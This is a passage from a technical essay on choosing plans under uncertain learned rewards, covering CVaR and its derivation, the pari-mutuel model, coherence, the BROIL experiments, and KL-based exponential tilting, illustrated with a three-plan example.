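No other weights give the agent a lower average payoff. Suppose the opponent put some weight on one hypothesis while another with a lower payoff was still below its cap. Moving a little of that weight to the second hypothesis would reduce the average, so the original weights were not the opponent's best.

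A short calculation proves the same thing and the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula as well. Take any permitted weights and any number t. Since the weights add up to 1,

Σ q_i · U_i = t + Σ q_i · (U_i − t)

≥ t − Σ q_i · max(t − U_i, 0)

≥ t − (1/α) · Σ p_i · max(t − U_i, 0)

The second line leaves out the hypotheses with payoffs above t, which could only raise the total. The third line uses the cap on each weight. So for every t, the average payoff is at least the last expression, whatever weights the opponent picks.

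Take the weights from the three steps above, and let t be the payoff of the last hypothesis to receive weight. Every hypothesis with a payoff above t has zero weight, so the second line equals the first. Every hypothesis with a payoff below t is at its cap, so the third line equals the second. The opponent's average is therefore the lowest possible, the formula's value at this t is the highest possible, and both equal the tail average.

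The caps also explain the two limits of CVaR. At α = 1, the weights add up to 1 only if every hypothesis is at its cap, which gives the posterior mean. As α falls, the caps stop mattering, and with a finite list of hypotheses CVaR falls to the worst payoff before α reaches 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that this happens whenever the worst outcome has probability at least α. In the example, CVaR agrees with maximin at every α up to 0.02.

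### The three plans at every level of caution

When α is 0.10 or more, the worst part of the posterior includes all of H3 and H2 and some of H1. The scores are then 10 − 1.56/α for plan A, 8 − 0.64/α for plan B and 5 for plan C. Plan C scores highest when α is below 0.64/3, or about 0.213, including when it is below 0.10. Plan B scores highest from there up to α = 0.46, and plan A scores highest above that.

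| α | Largest factor 1/α | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.44 | 7.36 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.88 | 6.72 | 5 | A |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.80 | 5.87 | 5 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | −5.60 | 1.60 | 5 | C |
| 0.05 | 20 | −19.20 | 1.20 | 5 | C |
| 0.02 | 50 | −60 | 0 | 5 | C |

Between the two crossing points, the agent picks the compromise plan B, which an agent using a hard set would not pick at any level of coverage. Plan B does slightly worse under the probable hypotheses but avoids a large loss under H3, so an agent prefers B only if it gives H3 some, but not all, of the weight.

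Watson and Holmes suggest using the first crossing point as a diagnostic. Here, plan A has the best average but stops being the best choice once α falls to 0.46, which corresponds to a reweighting factor of about 2.2. This suggests that the choice of A depends on fairly accurate probabilities. Watson and Holmes illustrate their diagnostics with a fictitious decision about whether to fund a vaccine. Keeping the existing treatment has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its worst outcomes are worse. A plot of CVaR at every level separates the two options more clearly than their averages do.

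### What the factor 1/α protects against

Suppose the agent's posterior is wrong, but no hypothesis's correct probability is more than 1/α times the probability the agent assigns it. The correct probabilities are then among the weights the opponent could have chosen, so the plan's expected payoff under them is at least its CVaR. At α = 0.05, the correct probability of H3 could be as high as 0.4 and plan B would still have an expected payoff of at least 1.2.

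The protection holds only if the agent has not underestimated any hypothesis by more than the bound allows. Overestimates can be any size, because the opponent can reduce a weight to zero. A hypothesis with a posterior of zero stays at zero however small α is, so CVaR does not help if the agent never considered the right hypothesis.

The guarantee sets a lower limit on the expected payoff, but the agent may still pick a plan that isn't the best under the correct probabilities. In the earlier case where the correct probability of H3 is 0.04, plan B is slightly better than plan A, but an agent that allows for errors of a factor of two (α = 0.5) still picks A. This is because the opponent can double the weight of H2 as well as that of H3, and extra weight on H2 hurts B more than A. The lower limit still holds, since A's expected payoff under the correct probabilities is 7.04, above its CVaR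 of 6.88.

CVaR is also a lower limit on a plan's true payoff whenever the true value hypothesis has a posterior of at least α, because the opponent can then put all the weight on that hypothesis. By the argument from Ville's theorem in the previous section, if the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.005 is a valid lower limit for all time with probability at least 95 per cent. At α = 0.05 there is no such guarantee for H3, and if H3 were true, plan A's payoff would be −60, below its CVaR of −19.2.

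Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for agents that know their reward but not how the world works. In their example, an automated taxi does not know the day's traffic conditions and also meets random delays at traffic lights. Maximizing the CVaR of its total reward protects the taxi against an opponent who can make both bad traffic and bad luck at the lights more probable. The opponent can multiply each probability by some factor, but the product of the two factors may not exceed 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so an opponent who makes heavy traffic four times as probable can make a run of red lights at most five times as probable. Each payoff U_i is already an average over this kind of luck, so an agent that applies CVaR to the U_i reserves the entire factor of 1/α for errors about values.

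### The same weights in a betting model

Probability theorists arrived at the same limits by thinking about bookmakers. The fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if a horse wins is the probability P that it will win. A bookmaker who wants a profit multiplies the price by 1 + δ, where δ is the mark-up (unrelated to the error probability δ of the previous section). Nobody should pay more than 1 for a ticket that pays at most 1, so the price is

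min{(1 + δ) · P, 1}

In *The Pari-Mutuel Model*, Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon (2009) credit the model's name to Walley. He treated the marked-up price as an upper probability, the highest probability the event might reasonably have. The model describes every probability distribution that stays at or below these upper limits, for single horses and groups of horses.

Montes, Miranda and Destercke prove in *Pari-Mutuel Probabilities as an Uncertainty Model* that the limits on single horses imply the limits on groups. A group's limit is either 1, which rules nothing out, or the sum of its members' limits, which a distribution cannot exceed if it respects each member's limit. If we replace horses with hypotheses and set 1 + δ = 1/α, the single-horse limits become the density bound q_i ≤ p_i/α. Pelessoni and colleagues show that the highest expected loss over the distributions that satisfy this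 bound is tail value-at-risk, another name for CVaR.

Montes and colleagues also describe the corners of the set. Each corner comes from ordering the hypotheses and giving each in turn as much of the remaining weight as its cap allows, as the opponent does. With ten hypotheses the set can have up to 1,260 corners, but the opponent can find the worst one by sorting the payoffs. In the three-plan example at α = 0.05, the set contains all weights that give H3 no more than 0.4 and has four corners.

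The betting interpretation does not help to choose α. A mark-up of 1 + δ is equivalent to charging the fair price and keeping a share 1 − α of every payout as commission. A commission of 20 per cent corresponds to α = 0.8, and one of 95 per cent to α = 0.05. Pelessoni and colleagues note that the commission should be close to 0 when the model describes betting but fairly close to 1 when it measures risk.

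### Learn first, then reweight

In the betting model, the order of learning and reweighting matters. Suppose two value hypotheses each have a probability of one half and α is 0.8, so the opponent can give either of them a weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The agent then watches a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with values. If it applies the density bound to the four combinations of hypothesis and toss before the toss, and updates every permitted distribution after seeing the coin, the formulas of Pelessoni and colleagues give a wider range for each hypothesis, between 0.167 and 0.833, whichever side comes up.

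This effect, called dilation, becomes extreme for cautious agents. At α = 0.05, after any observation the agent had given a probability of 0.95 or less, the probability of every hypothesis that remains possible but unproven ranges from 0 to 1. This brings back Savage's complaint that an agent using Wald's rule may have no reason to look at evidence.

An agent avoids the problem by updating its own posterior first and then applying the density bound to the result. In the example, the coin leaves the posterior unchanged, so the range stays between 0.375 and 0.625. But the opponent gets the full factor of 1/α again after every observation, so the agent may abandon a plan that had the highest CVaR at the start. Rigter and colleagues instead track how much of the factor the opponent has used along each course of events and allow only the remainder.

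### Coherence and whether risks add up

Javed and colleagues list coherence first among their reasons for using CVaR. Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced the idea in 1999 as a set of minimum requirements for a measure of financial risk. For payoffs, the requirements are as follows:

- Adding a fixed amount to a plan's payoff under every hypothesis adds the same amount to its score.
- Multiplying all its payoffs by a positive number multiplies its score by that number.
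- A plan that pays at least as much as another under every hypothesis scores at least as high.
- If an agent carries out two plans together and their payoffs add up, the combined score is at least the sum of the separate scores.

The last requirement is called subadditivity because, for losses, the combined risk is at most the sum of the separate risks. CVaR satisfies it because the opponent must choose one set of weights against both plans together, which is never worse for the agent than facing the worst weights for each plan separately.

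VaR fails this requirement. Suppose two projects each lose 100 under one hypothesis and pay 0 otherwise. The two hypotheses are different, and each has a probability of 4 per cent. At α = 0.05, each project has a VaR of 0. Together they lose 100 with a probability of 8 per cent, so the combined VaR is −100. A supervisor who checked the VaR of each project separately would see no risk in either. CVaR is −80 for each project and −100 for the pair.

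Watson and Holmes doubt that coherence is an appropriate requirement for decisions in general, because they think subadditivity fails in many applications. In their example, one gamble loses £10 if a coin lands heads and another loses £10 if it lands tails, so someone who takes both on the same toss is certain to lose £10. CVaR is still subadditive in this example, because at α = 0.5 each gamble has a CVaR of −£10 and so does the pair, which is better than the −£20 sum of the separate CVaRs.

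The objection is more convincing when payoffs are not additive. Two medicines may each be safe alone but dangerous together, so we cannot work out the combination's score from their separate scores. A rule about sums does not apply in such cases, so it gives no reason to prefer or reject CVaR.

Coherence counts against VaR but not against hard sets. Watson and Holmes note that expected loss and minimax are both coherent, and the worst payoff over a fixed set of hypotheses meets all four requirements above.

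### Finding the best plan

CVaR is also often easy to optimize. Suppose a robot has one hour to clean. Under one hypothesis, only a clean kitchen has value, and under another, equally probable one, only a clean bathroom does. Spending the hour in one room scores 10 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. If scores are proportional to time, splitting the hour evenly scores 5 under both hypotheses and has a CVaR of 5.

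In general, when payoffs are linear in the quantities the agent controls, a mixture of two plans scores at least as high as the corresponding average of their scores. This means that a search that keeps improving the plan cannot get stuck on a minor peak. Rockafellar and Uryasev show how to turn such a problem into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large. The agent chooses the plan, the threshold t and one extra number z_i for each hypothesis, and maximizes

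t − (1/α) · Σ p_i · z_i, where z_i ≥ t − U_i and z_i ≥ 0

Maximizing VaR has no comparable shortcut. Javed and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The worst payoff over a hard set, like CVaR, is easy to maximize once the set is known, but Bengio and colleagues had difficulty finding the set.

When the policy is a neural network, the payoffs are no longer linear in the network's weights, and a search can stop at a local optimum. Javed and colleagues improve such policies in small steps. At each step, they run the current policy, score the same runs under every reward hypothesis, find t by trying each payoff, and adjust the policy to do better under the hypotheses in the tail. This takes more computation than training on one reward but no additional experience of the environment.

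### How to choose α

Critics can fairly question setting α to 0.05, because the posterior does not determine α, and in the three-plan example an agent can justify any of the plans by choosing a suitable value. The coverage β of a hard set has the same problem. Gotoh and colleagues criticize the custom of making a set large enough to contain the truth with 90, 95 or 99 per cent confidence. These levels are chosen without regard to the data or the decision, so there is no reason to expect them to give good results. This criticism applies even more directly to β than to α because it concerns coverage.

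In one respect α is easier to choose, because 1/α is the largest factor by which the agent may have underestimated a hypothesis's probability. A designer can try to estimate this factor, for example by recomputing the posterior with several reasonable priors and several values of k, the demonstrator's reliability. If the probability of H3 rises from 0.02 to at most 0.06, and no other hypothesis rises by a larger factor, then α = 1/3 covers the whole range and the agent picks plan B.

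A mistake in α also tends to matter less than a mistake in β. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes continuously with α. The choice still switches from C to B when α is about 0.213, but the two plans have equal scores there, so an agent that sets α slightly to the wrong side of that value loses almost nothing by its own measure. With a hard set, by contrast, plan A's score falls from 8 to −60 as β passes 0.98.

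CVaR also ignores how losses are spread within the tail, a less obvious weakness. A plan D that pays 10 under H1 and −5.6 under both H2 and H3 has the same CVaR as plan A at every α from 0.10 to 1, although plan A's worst payoff is −60. Gotoh and colleagues explain why this happens when α is close to 1. CVaR is then below the plan's mean payoff by an amount that depends only on how far the best payoff lies above that mean, and this distance is the same for both plans.

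One remedy is to combine the posterior mean with CVaR at a small α, as Javed and colleagues do. With 70 per cent of the weight on the mean and 30 per cent on CVaR at α = 0.05, plan A scores about 0.1, D 4.2, C 5 and B 5.5. Gotoh and colleagues show that such a mixture still corresponds to an opponent with limited weights, but one who can no longer drop a hypothesis completely. Here, each weight must be between 0.7 and 6.7 times its hypothesis's posterior probability.

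Gotoh and colleagues recommend solving the problem at many levels of caution, instead of fixing one in advance, and comparing each solution's loss in average performance with its gain in robustness. In the three-plan example, moving from A to B lowers the posterior mean by 1.08 and raises CVaR at α = 0.05 by 20.4. Moving from B to C lowers the mean by another 2.36 and raises CVaR by only 3.8.

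## Experiments with CVaR on learned reward functions

Brown and colleagues introduced the mixture of posterior mean and CVaR into learning from demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), looks for the policy that maximizes

λ · (posterior mean payoff) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α

An agent with λ = 1 maximizes the average, and one with λ = 0 considers only the tail.

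### Planning with frequencies

A policy's payoff is not linear in the probabilities with which it picks actions, because early choices affect which situations come up later. BROIL gets around this by planning with frequencies. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in situation s, where a visit t steps into the future counts only γ^t. The payoff under hypothesis i is then a plain weighted sum:

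U_i = Σ R_i(s, a) · u(s, a)

Not every table of frequencies is possible. The agent can act in a situation only as often as it starts there or arrives there, so for every s

Σ_a u(s, a) = p_0(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · u(s′, a′)

where p_0(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over every situation s′ and action a′ that could lead to s. These constraints are linear too, so the linear program for CVaR still works with u as the plan. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for situation s gives the probability of taking action a there.

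The method needs a finite list of situations and known transition probabilities. It is fast within those limits. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 squares in about two minutes on a laptop.

### Payoff or regret

BROIL can score a policy by its payoff or by its payoff minus the demonstrator's, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret. This choice can change which plan the agent picks. Suppose the demonstrator in the three-plan example follows plan B. At α = 0.05, plan B scores 0 by definition. Plan C scores −3, because it does 3 points worse than B under H1, and H1 now makes up the whole tail. Plan A scores −22.8. The agent therefore picks B, whereas it would pick C if plans were scored by payoff alone.

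Subtracting the demonstrator's payoff also gives worst-case rules the common zero point they need. If someone adds 70 to every payoff under H3, the subtraction cancels it. But the agent then treats departures from the demonstrator as risky wherever the posterior is wide, even if the demonstrator was not being careful.

### The 2020 experiments

In the first of two small case studies, a factory must decide when to replace parts in machines that pass through four stages of wear. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of a very high cost, which grows with age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α to 0.01, so the tail was the worst 20. The agent with λ = 1 never replaced parts. The agent with λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate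 values of λ led to a much higher CVaR with a slightly lower average payoff. The study had no worst-case baseline, and maximin over all possible costs would have been useless because neither cost has an upper limit.

In the other case study, an agent saw a single demonstration on a grid of red and white squares, in which the demonstrator kept to white squares on the way to an exit. The demonstration did not show how bad red was, or what to do in a corner where the shortest way out crossed red squares. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α to 0.05. With λ = 1, the agent took the shortcut through red. With λ = 0, the regret version avoided red completely, and the payoff version crossed one red square, because white squares probably carried a penalty too, which would add up over a long detour.

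The maximin baseline was a version of Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire published in 2008. It includes every reward function whose weights on red and white have absolute values summing to at most 1, however badly that function fits the demonstration. This class contains the negative of each of its reward functions, so the worst case is minus the largest difference between the agent and the demonstrator in time spent on either colour. The agent therefore does best by matching the demonstrator's times exactly.

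Suppose the demonstrator spends 8 steps on white squares and the agent finds a way out that takes 5. LPAL scores this improvement as −3, because the class includes a reward function that gives positive reward for time on white squares. A demonstrator who heads for the exit is evidence against that function, so a credible set could exclude it. The original LPAL assumed that the designer knows which features are good, which rules out reward functions with the opposite signs. Brown and colleagues dropped this assumption because BROIL was not given that information.

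LPAL's policy avoided red but moved so randomly that it did not always finish quickly. The other baseline, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, ignores risk and also tries to match the demonstrator's times. Its policy sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes walked away from the exit. BROIL beat both baselines on posterior mean and CVaR.

This result is weak evidence about hard sets. LPAL's set has no chosen coverage, so its excessive caution comes from not using the posterior. The scoring also favoured BROIL, whose linear program finds the best available combinations of mean and CVaR. No policy could have beaten it on both, including one from a well-chosen credible set.

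### Policy gradients and short lists of hypotheses

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous movement and unknown dynamics by improving a policy in small steps. They first tested it with reward distributions that they wrote themselves:

- A cart moves along a track, and its reward is its position times an unknown number b, with seven equally probable values from −1 to 0.2. Going left pays on average but loses if b is 0.2, so the centre is safest.
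- A point-shaped robot can reach its goal faster through a grey region. Entering the region is worth 50, 40, 0, −40 or −500, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is +5.
- A robot arm can pass through a region that gives a bonus of 2 with probability 0.8, a penalty of 2 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing.

As λ fell, the cart and the point robot had lower average returns but better CVaR, and the arm entered its uncertain region less often. However, the point robot did worse on both mean and CVaR with λ = 0 than with λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training when the agent optimizes only CVaR.

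These tests cannot distinguish CVaR from a hard set, because CVaR equals the worst payoff when every hypothesis has a probability of at least α. The lowest probabilities were 0.14, 0.05 and 0.1, and α was 0.05, 0.04 and 0.1 respectively. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, a hard set with coverage 1 − α would have included every hypothesis, so the two objectives would have been the same.

The later tests learned rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. In one, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border around it. In another, a robot arm had to reach targets after training on demonstrations that never entered the uncertain region.

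| Method | What it does | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in uncertain region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copies actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | Imitates behaviour | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | GAIL with CVaR over runs | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| PBRL | Uses the best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | Uses the posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
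| Policy-gradient BROIL | Mixes mean and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX is the most informative baseline because BROIL used the same technique to learn its posterior. In the rubbish task, the mean reward for being in the white area was about as high as for collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Many reward functions in the posterior gave the white area a negative value, so a cautious robot could not rely on staying there. RAIL also uses CVaR, but over lucky and unlucky runs under a single reward function, so it does not protect against that function being wrong.

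BROIL has a large advantage in collecting rubbish but a less secure one in avoiding the border. In an additional comparison with GAIL, BROIL collected 9.2 pieces and spent 2.0 steps in the border, which is more steps than PBRL or Bayesian REX spent there in the main results. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best of several values of λ, 0.8. They kept 20 samples from the posterior and set α to 0.05, so CVaR was again the minimum. With λ = 0.8, this gave the worst reward function 24 per cent of the weight instead of its original 5 per cent.

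In the video game Boxing, with λ = 0.3, BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it took, while the averages for the other five methods ranged from −15.0 to 1.7. Javed and colleagues did not include a maximin baseline in any of these tests. They note that existing maximin methods either work only on small, discrete problems or have to solve the whole planning problem hundreds of times.

### A 2026 test with an independent check on the posterior

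BROIL's performance depends on the posterior, which is expensive to compute. The usual samplers propose a reward function, solve the planning problem for it, and repeat this thousands of times. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by learning a distribution over Q, the value of each action followed by optimal behaviour. Rewards follow from Q in one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next situation. A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, and a measure of how the values vary together. The method, called QVIRL, approximates both Q and the resulting rewards by normal distributions.

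Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation, and with ValueWalk, a slow sampler that served as the reference. They used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. For each posterior, one agent maximized the mean and another maximized CVaR at α = 0.1. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns use the ValueWalk posterior, under which returns can exceed 100.

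| Posterior | Agent maximizes | True reward | Posterior mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With the two good posteriors, CVaR made little difference to the tail. The gains of 2.2 and 0.7 are smaller than the standard errors, which range from 2.3 to 3.9. All the agents faced the same grids, so a grid-by-grid comparison might detect smaller effects, but Bajgar and colleagues report only separate standard errors. For QVIRL, CVaR improved the tail by 0.7 but lowered the posterior mean by 16.8 points. One likely reason for the small gains is that these grids contain no rare disaster like the one under H3. Each square's reward is drawn independently from a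 normal distribution, so good and bad surprises partly cancel along a path.

CVaR improved all three measures with AVRIL. AVRIL's posterior is badly overconfident, as its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for QVIRL. The improvement therefore gives some support to the idea that caution helps most when the probabilities are wrong. But this is only one case, and AVRIL may have other faults, since its ordinary policy does worse than random.

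The best policy under the true reward had a CVaR of −4.1, because it crossed squares about which the demonstrations gave no information. A high CVaR therefore shows that a policy is safe given the evidence, but an excellent policy can have a low CVaR. The study had no worst-case baseline, and it did not measure CVaR in its larger tests, which used a simulated moon lander, highway driving and two Atari games.

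### Comparisons with other worst-case rules

Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, came closer to comparing hard sets with soft reweighting. They tested BROIL against several methods, including one that uses a hard set with a chosen coverage: it takes the worst case over a region that contains the rewards with 99 per cent confidence. Their new method, which maximizes a mixture of mean and VaR while allowing for errors in the reward distribution, did best on average payoff and on VaR at 5, 10 and 15 per cent. The scoring again favoured the new method, because it optimizes those quantities while BROIL optimizes CVaR.

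They also give a reason to prefer VaR to CVaR. In a simulation, a decision maker saw 1,000 sampled rewards for each of two actions, one of which was always better by a fixed amount, and had to identify the better one from the estimated tail. With heavy-tailed rewards, VaR at 10 per cent identified it more often than CVaR did. This matters when data are scarce, which is less of a problem for an agent with a posterior because it can usually draw more samples by computing for longer. The rubbish task, however, used only 20 samples, which leaves just one in the tail.

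Recent work on language models mostly uses different worst cases. Developers train these models with a reward model, a program that learns from human comparisons to score answers. Some train an ensemble of reward models to see where they disagree. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over the members of an ensemble. This set includes every member equally, so its coverage depends on how many models the developer trained. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) limits the rewards in the worst case with a correlation parameter, which it varies from 0.1 to 0.9. Its language-model baseline is the average of five reward models. Neither paper derives its set from a posterior with a chosen coverage.

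*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that taking the minimum reward across an ensemble can do worse than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. The paper suggests CVaR for heavy-tailed reward distributions, but it is theoretical and does not test this suggestion.

Other studies apply CVaR to other kinds of uncertainty. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the worst answers a model might give under one reward model. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) deals with uncertain dynamics. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), an agent knows that crashes are bad but has rarely seen the hazard that causes them. The agent entered the hazard while observations were few if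 it applied CVaR to its single best estimate of the crash probability, but stayed safe throughout if it applied CVaR over a set of plausible probabilities. The two methods can therefore be combined, using a set to handle unknown probabilities and CVaR to handle chance outcomes.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would give a hard set and CVaR the same posterior, the same plans and the same amount of caution. BROIL's experiment on a grid of red and white squares would need only small changes. The sampler already computes the relative probability of each of the 2,000 reward functions. An experimenter could keep the most probable 95 per cent and maximize the smallest U_i among them, which can also be done with a linear program.

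Matching the caution is harder, because β = 0.95 and α = 0.05 do not make the two rules equally cautious. Suppose the posterior over the rewards of d squares is normal, as in QVIRL's approximation. A policy's payoff then has a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and both rules score the policy as m minus a multiple of σ. For CVaR at α = 0.05, the multiple is 2.06, whatever the number of squares. For a 95 per cent credible set, it is 1.96 for one square, 4.3 for ten and 9.1 for 64. It grows because the set has to contain 95 per cent of the joint posterior over all the rewards, although the payoff depends on only one combination of them. This also makes a 99 per cent region like the one in Ruan and colleagues' comparison very cautious when many rewards are unknown.

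The rules can be matched by adjusting α and β until both give up the same amount of posterior mean payoff. With a normal posterior, however, they would then have the same multiple and choose equally good policies. The test can distinguish them only if the posterior is skewed and some disastrous hypotheses have probabilities below α.

The experimenter should score both rules by their payoff under a hidden true reward, since scoring by CVaR would favour one rule and scoring by the worst payoff over the set would favour the other. The experimenter should also sometimes draw that reward from a different distribution than the agent's prior. Otherwise the test would favour averaging, as the exploding-bandit experiment did.

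## Reweighting by a penalty instead of a cap

CVaR limits how far the opponent may raise each hypothesis. Control engineers, economists and robust Bayesian statisticians have mostly limited something else, namely how far the weights as a whole may move from the posterior. In the history that Watson and Holmes give, the control theorist Peter Whittle let a hostile Nature choose the noise in an engineering system. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later adapted the idea to macroeconomic models that they did not fully trust. They measured distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

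KL(q, p) = Σ q_i · ln(q_i / p_i)

The divergence is zero when the weights equal the posterior. In the three-plan example, raising the weight on H3 from 0.02 to 0.04, with H1 and H2 shrinking in proportion, gives a divergence of 0.008. Raising it to 0.40 gives 0.90, and putting all the weight on H3 gives 3.9. The divergence is infinite if q puts any weight on a hypothesis with a posterior of zero, so under a KL limit, as under a cap, a hypothesis that the agent never considered gets no weight.

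In one version of the rule, the opponent may choose any weights within a radius r of the posterior. In the other, it may choose any weights, but the rule adds a penalty of 1/η per unit of distance from the posterior to the plan's score. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that economists mostly use the penalty version because it is easier to solve.

### The exponentially tilted worst case

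With a price, the opponent minimizes

Σ q_i · U_i + (1/η) · KL(q, p)

Let Z = Σ p_i · exp(−η · U_i), and consider the weights

q*_i = p_i · exp(−η · U_i) / Z

Solving this equation for U_i and substituting the result into the opponent's total gives

(1/η) · KL(q, q*) − (1/η) · ln Z

Only the first term depends on the opponent's choice. It is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so the worst-case weights are q* and the plan's score is −(1/η) · ln Z. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting, and η is the tilting strength.

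The same weights solve the version with a radius. Since q* minimizes the sum of average payoff and penalty, any weights that give a lower average payoff must be farther from the posterior. So q* gives the lowest average payoff of all weights that are no farther from the posterior than it is. Watson and Holmes prove the result this way, with losses in place of payoffs, and show that the tilting strength increases with the radius.

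As η approaches 0, the score approaches the posterior mean, and as η grows, it approaches the worst payoff among all hypotheses with nonzero probability. Watson and Holmes also show that for weak tilting, the average payoff falls at a rate equal to the payoff's variance under the posterior. This variance is 95.9 for plan A, 3.8 for plan B and 0 for plan C, so plan A is about 26 times as sensitive as plan B to small changes in the weights.

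### A cap and a penalty on the same plans

These are the weights that the opponent chooses under each rule:

| Weights | H1 | H2 | H3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, plan A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 8.4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05, plan A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −19.2 |
| Tilting at η = 0.1, plan A | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.96 | −57.0 |
| Tilting at η = 0.1, plan B | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 6.9 |

Under CVaR, the density bound caps H3's weight at 0.40 however large its loss is, but tilting has no such cap. Plan A scores 70 lower under H3 than under H1, so tilting multiplies the odds of H3 against H1 by exp(7), or about 1,100. For plan B the gap is only 8, so tilting multiplies the odds by about 2.2.

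After the opponent pays for the distance, plan A scores −21.3 and plan B scores 7.1, while plan C still scores 5. The agent picks B, although CVaR at α = 0.05 picks C. The ranges over which each plan wins are as follows:

| Setting | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, tail level α | above 0.46 | 0.213 to 0.46 | below 0.213 |
| KL radius r | below 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.43 | above 0.43 |
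| Tilting strength η | below 0.016 | 0.016 to 0.59 | above 0.59 |

The rules also differ when the agent fears only a modest error. If the probability of H3 might really be 0.04, a KL radius of 0.008 is just enough to cover this, and the agent switches to plan B, which is the better plan in that case. The CVaR agent with α = 0.5 stays with plan A, because its opponent may double the probability of H2 as well. A KL limit instead applies to all the opponent's changes together, so the opponent concentrates them where they lower the plan's expected value most.

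For very cautious agents, the order reverses. If no weight exceeds p_i/α, then no logarithm in the KL formula exceeds ln(1/α), and neither does their average. A radius of ln 20 (about 3.0) therefore includes every set of weights the opponent can choose under CVaR at α = 0.05. It also allows H3 a weight of up to 0.87. Ahmadi-Javid studied this worst case in 2012 and named it entropic value-at-risk.

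### Why the losses need thin tails

The formula for the score works only if Z is finite. Z is always finite for a finite list of hypotheses, but it can be infinite for a continuous posterior. If a plan's payoff is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, Z is finite and the score is m − η · σ²/2. But if the probability of a loss larger than x falls only as exp(−x/10), Z is infinite for every η of 0.1 or more. If that probability falls as a power of x, Z is infinite for every positive η. A plan with infinite Z scores minus infinity, so the agent cannot rank two such plans.

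This happens because the penalty for raising a hypothesis from a tiny probability p to a weight w is about (w/η) · ln(w/p), which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If losses grow faster than this as hypotheses become less probable, the opponent can always gain by shifting weight to an even less probable one. CVaR is finite whenever the average loss is finite, because it limits the increase in any hypothesis's probability to a factor of 1/α.

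Watson and Holmes assume that losses have a limit, which they consider reasonable in almost all applications. In finance, for example, one could cap any loss at the gross domestic product of the United States. A finite sample from the posterior also has a largest loss, so Z is finite for an agent that plans with 2,000 sampled reward functions. But the score can keep falling as the agent draws more samples, so sampling only hides the problem. Watson and Holmes warn that the error of such sample estimates grows quickly with the tilting strength.

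### Why this distance and not another

Many other penalties take the form Σ p_i · g(q_i/p_i) for some convex function g. One of them is half the average squared change in relative weight. With this penalty and moderate values of η, a plan's score is its mean minus η/2 times its variance, the criterion Markowitz introduced for choosing investments. At η = 0.1, this penalty raises the weight on H3 only to 0.16 when plan A is evaluated, because the weight grows linearly with the loss instead of exponentially.

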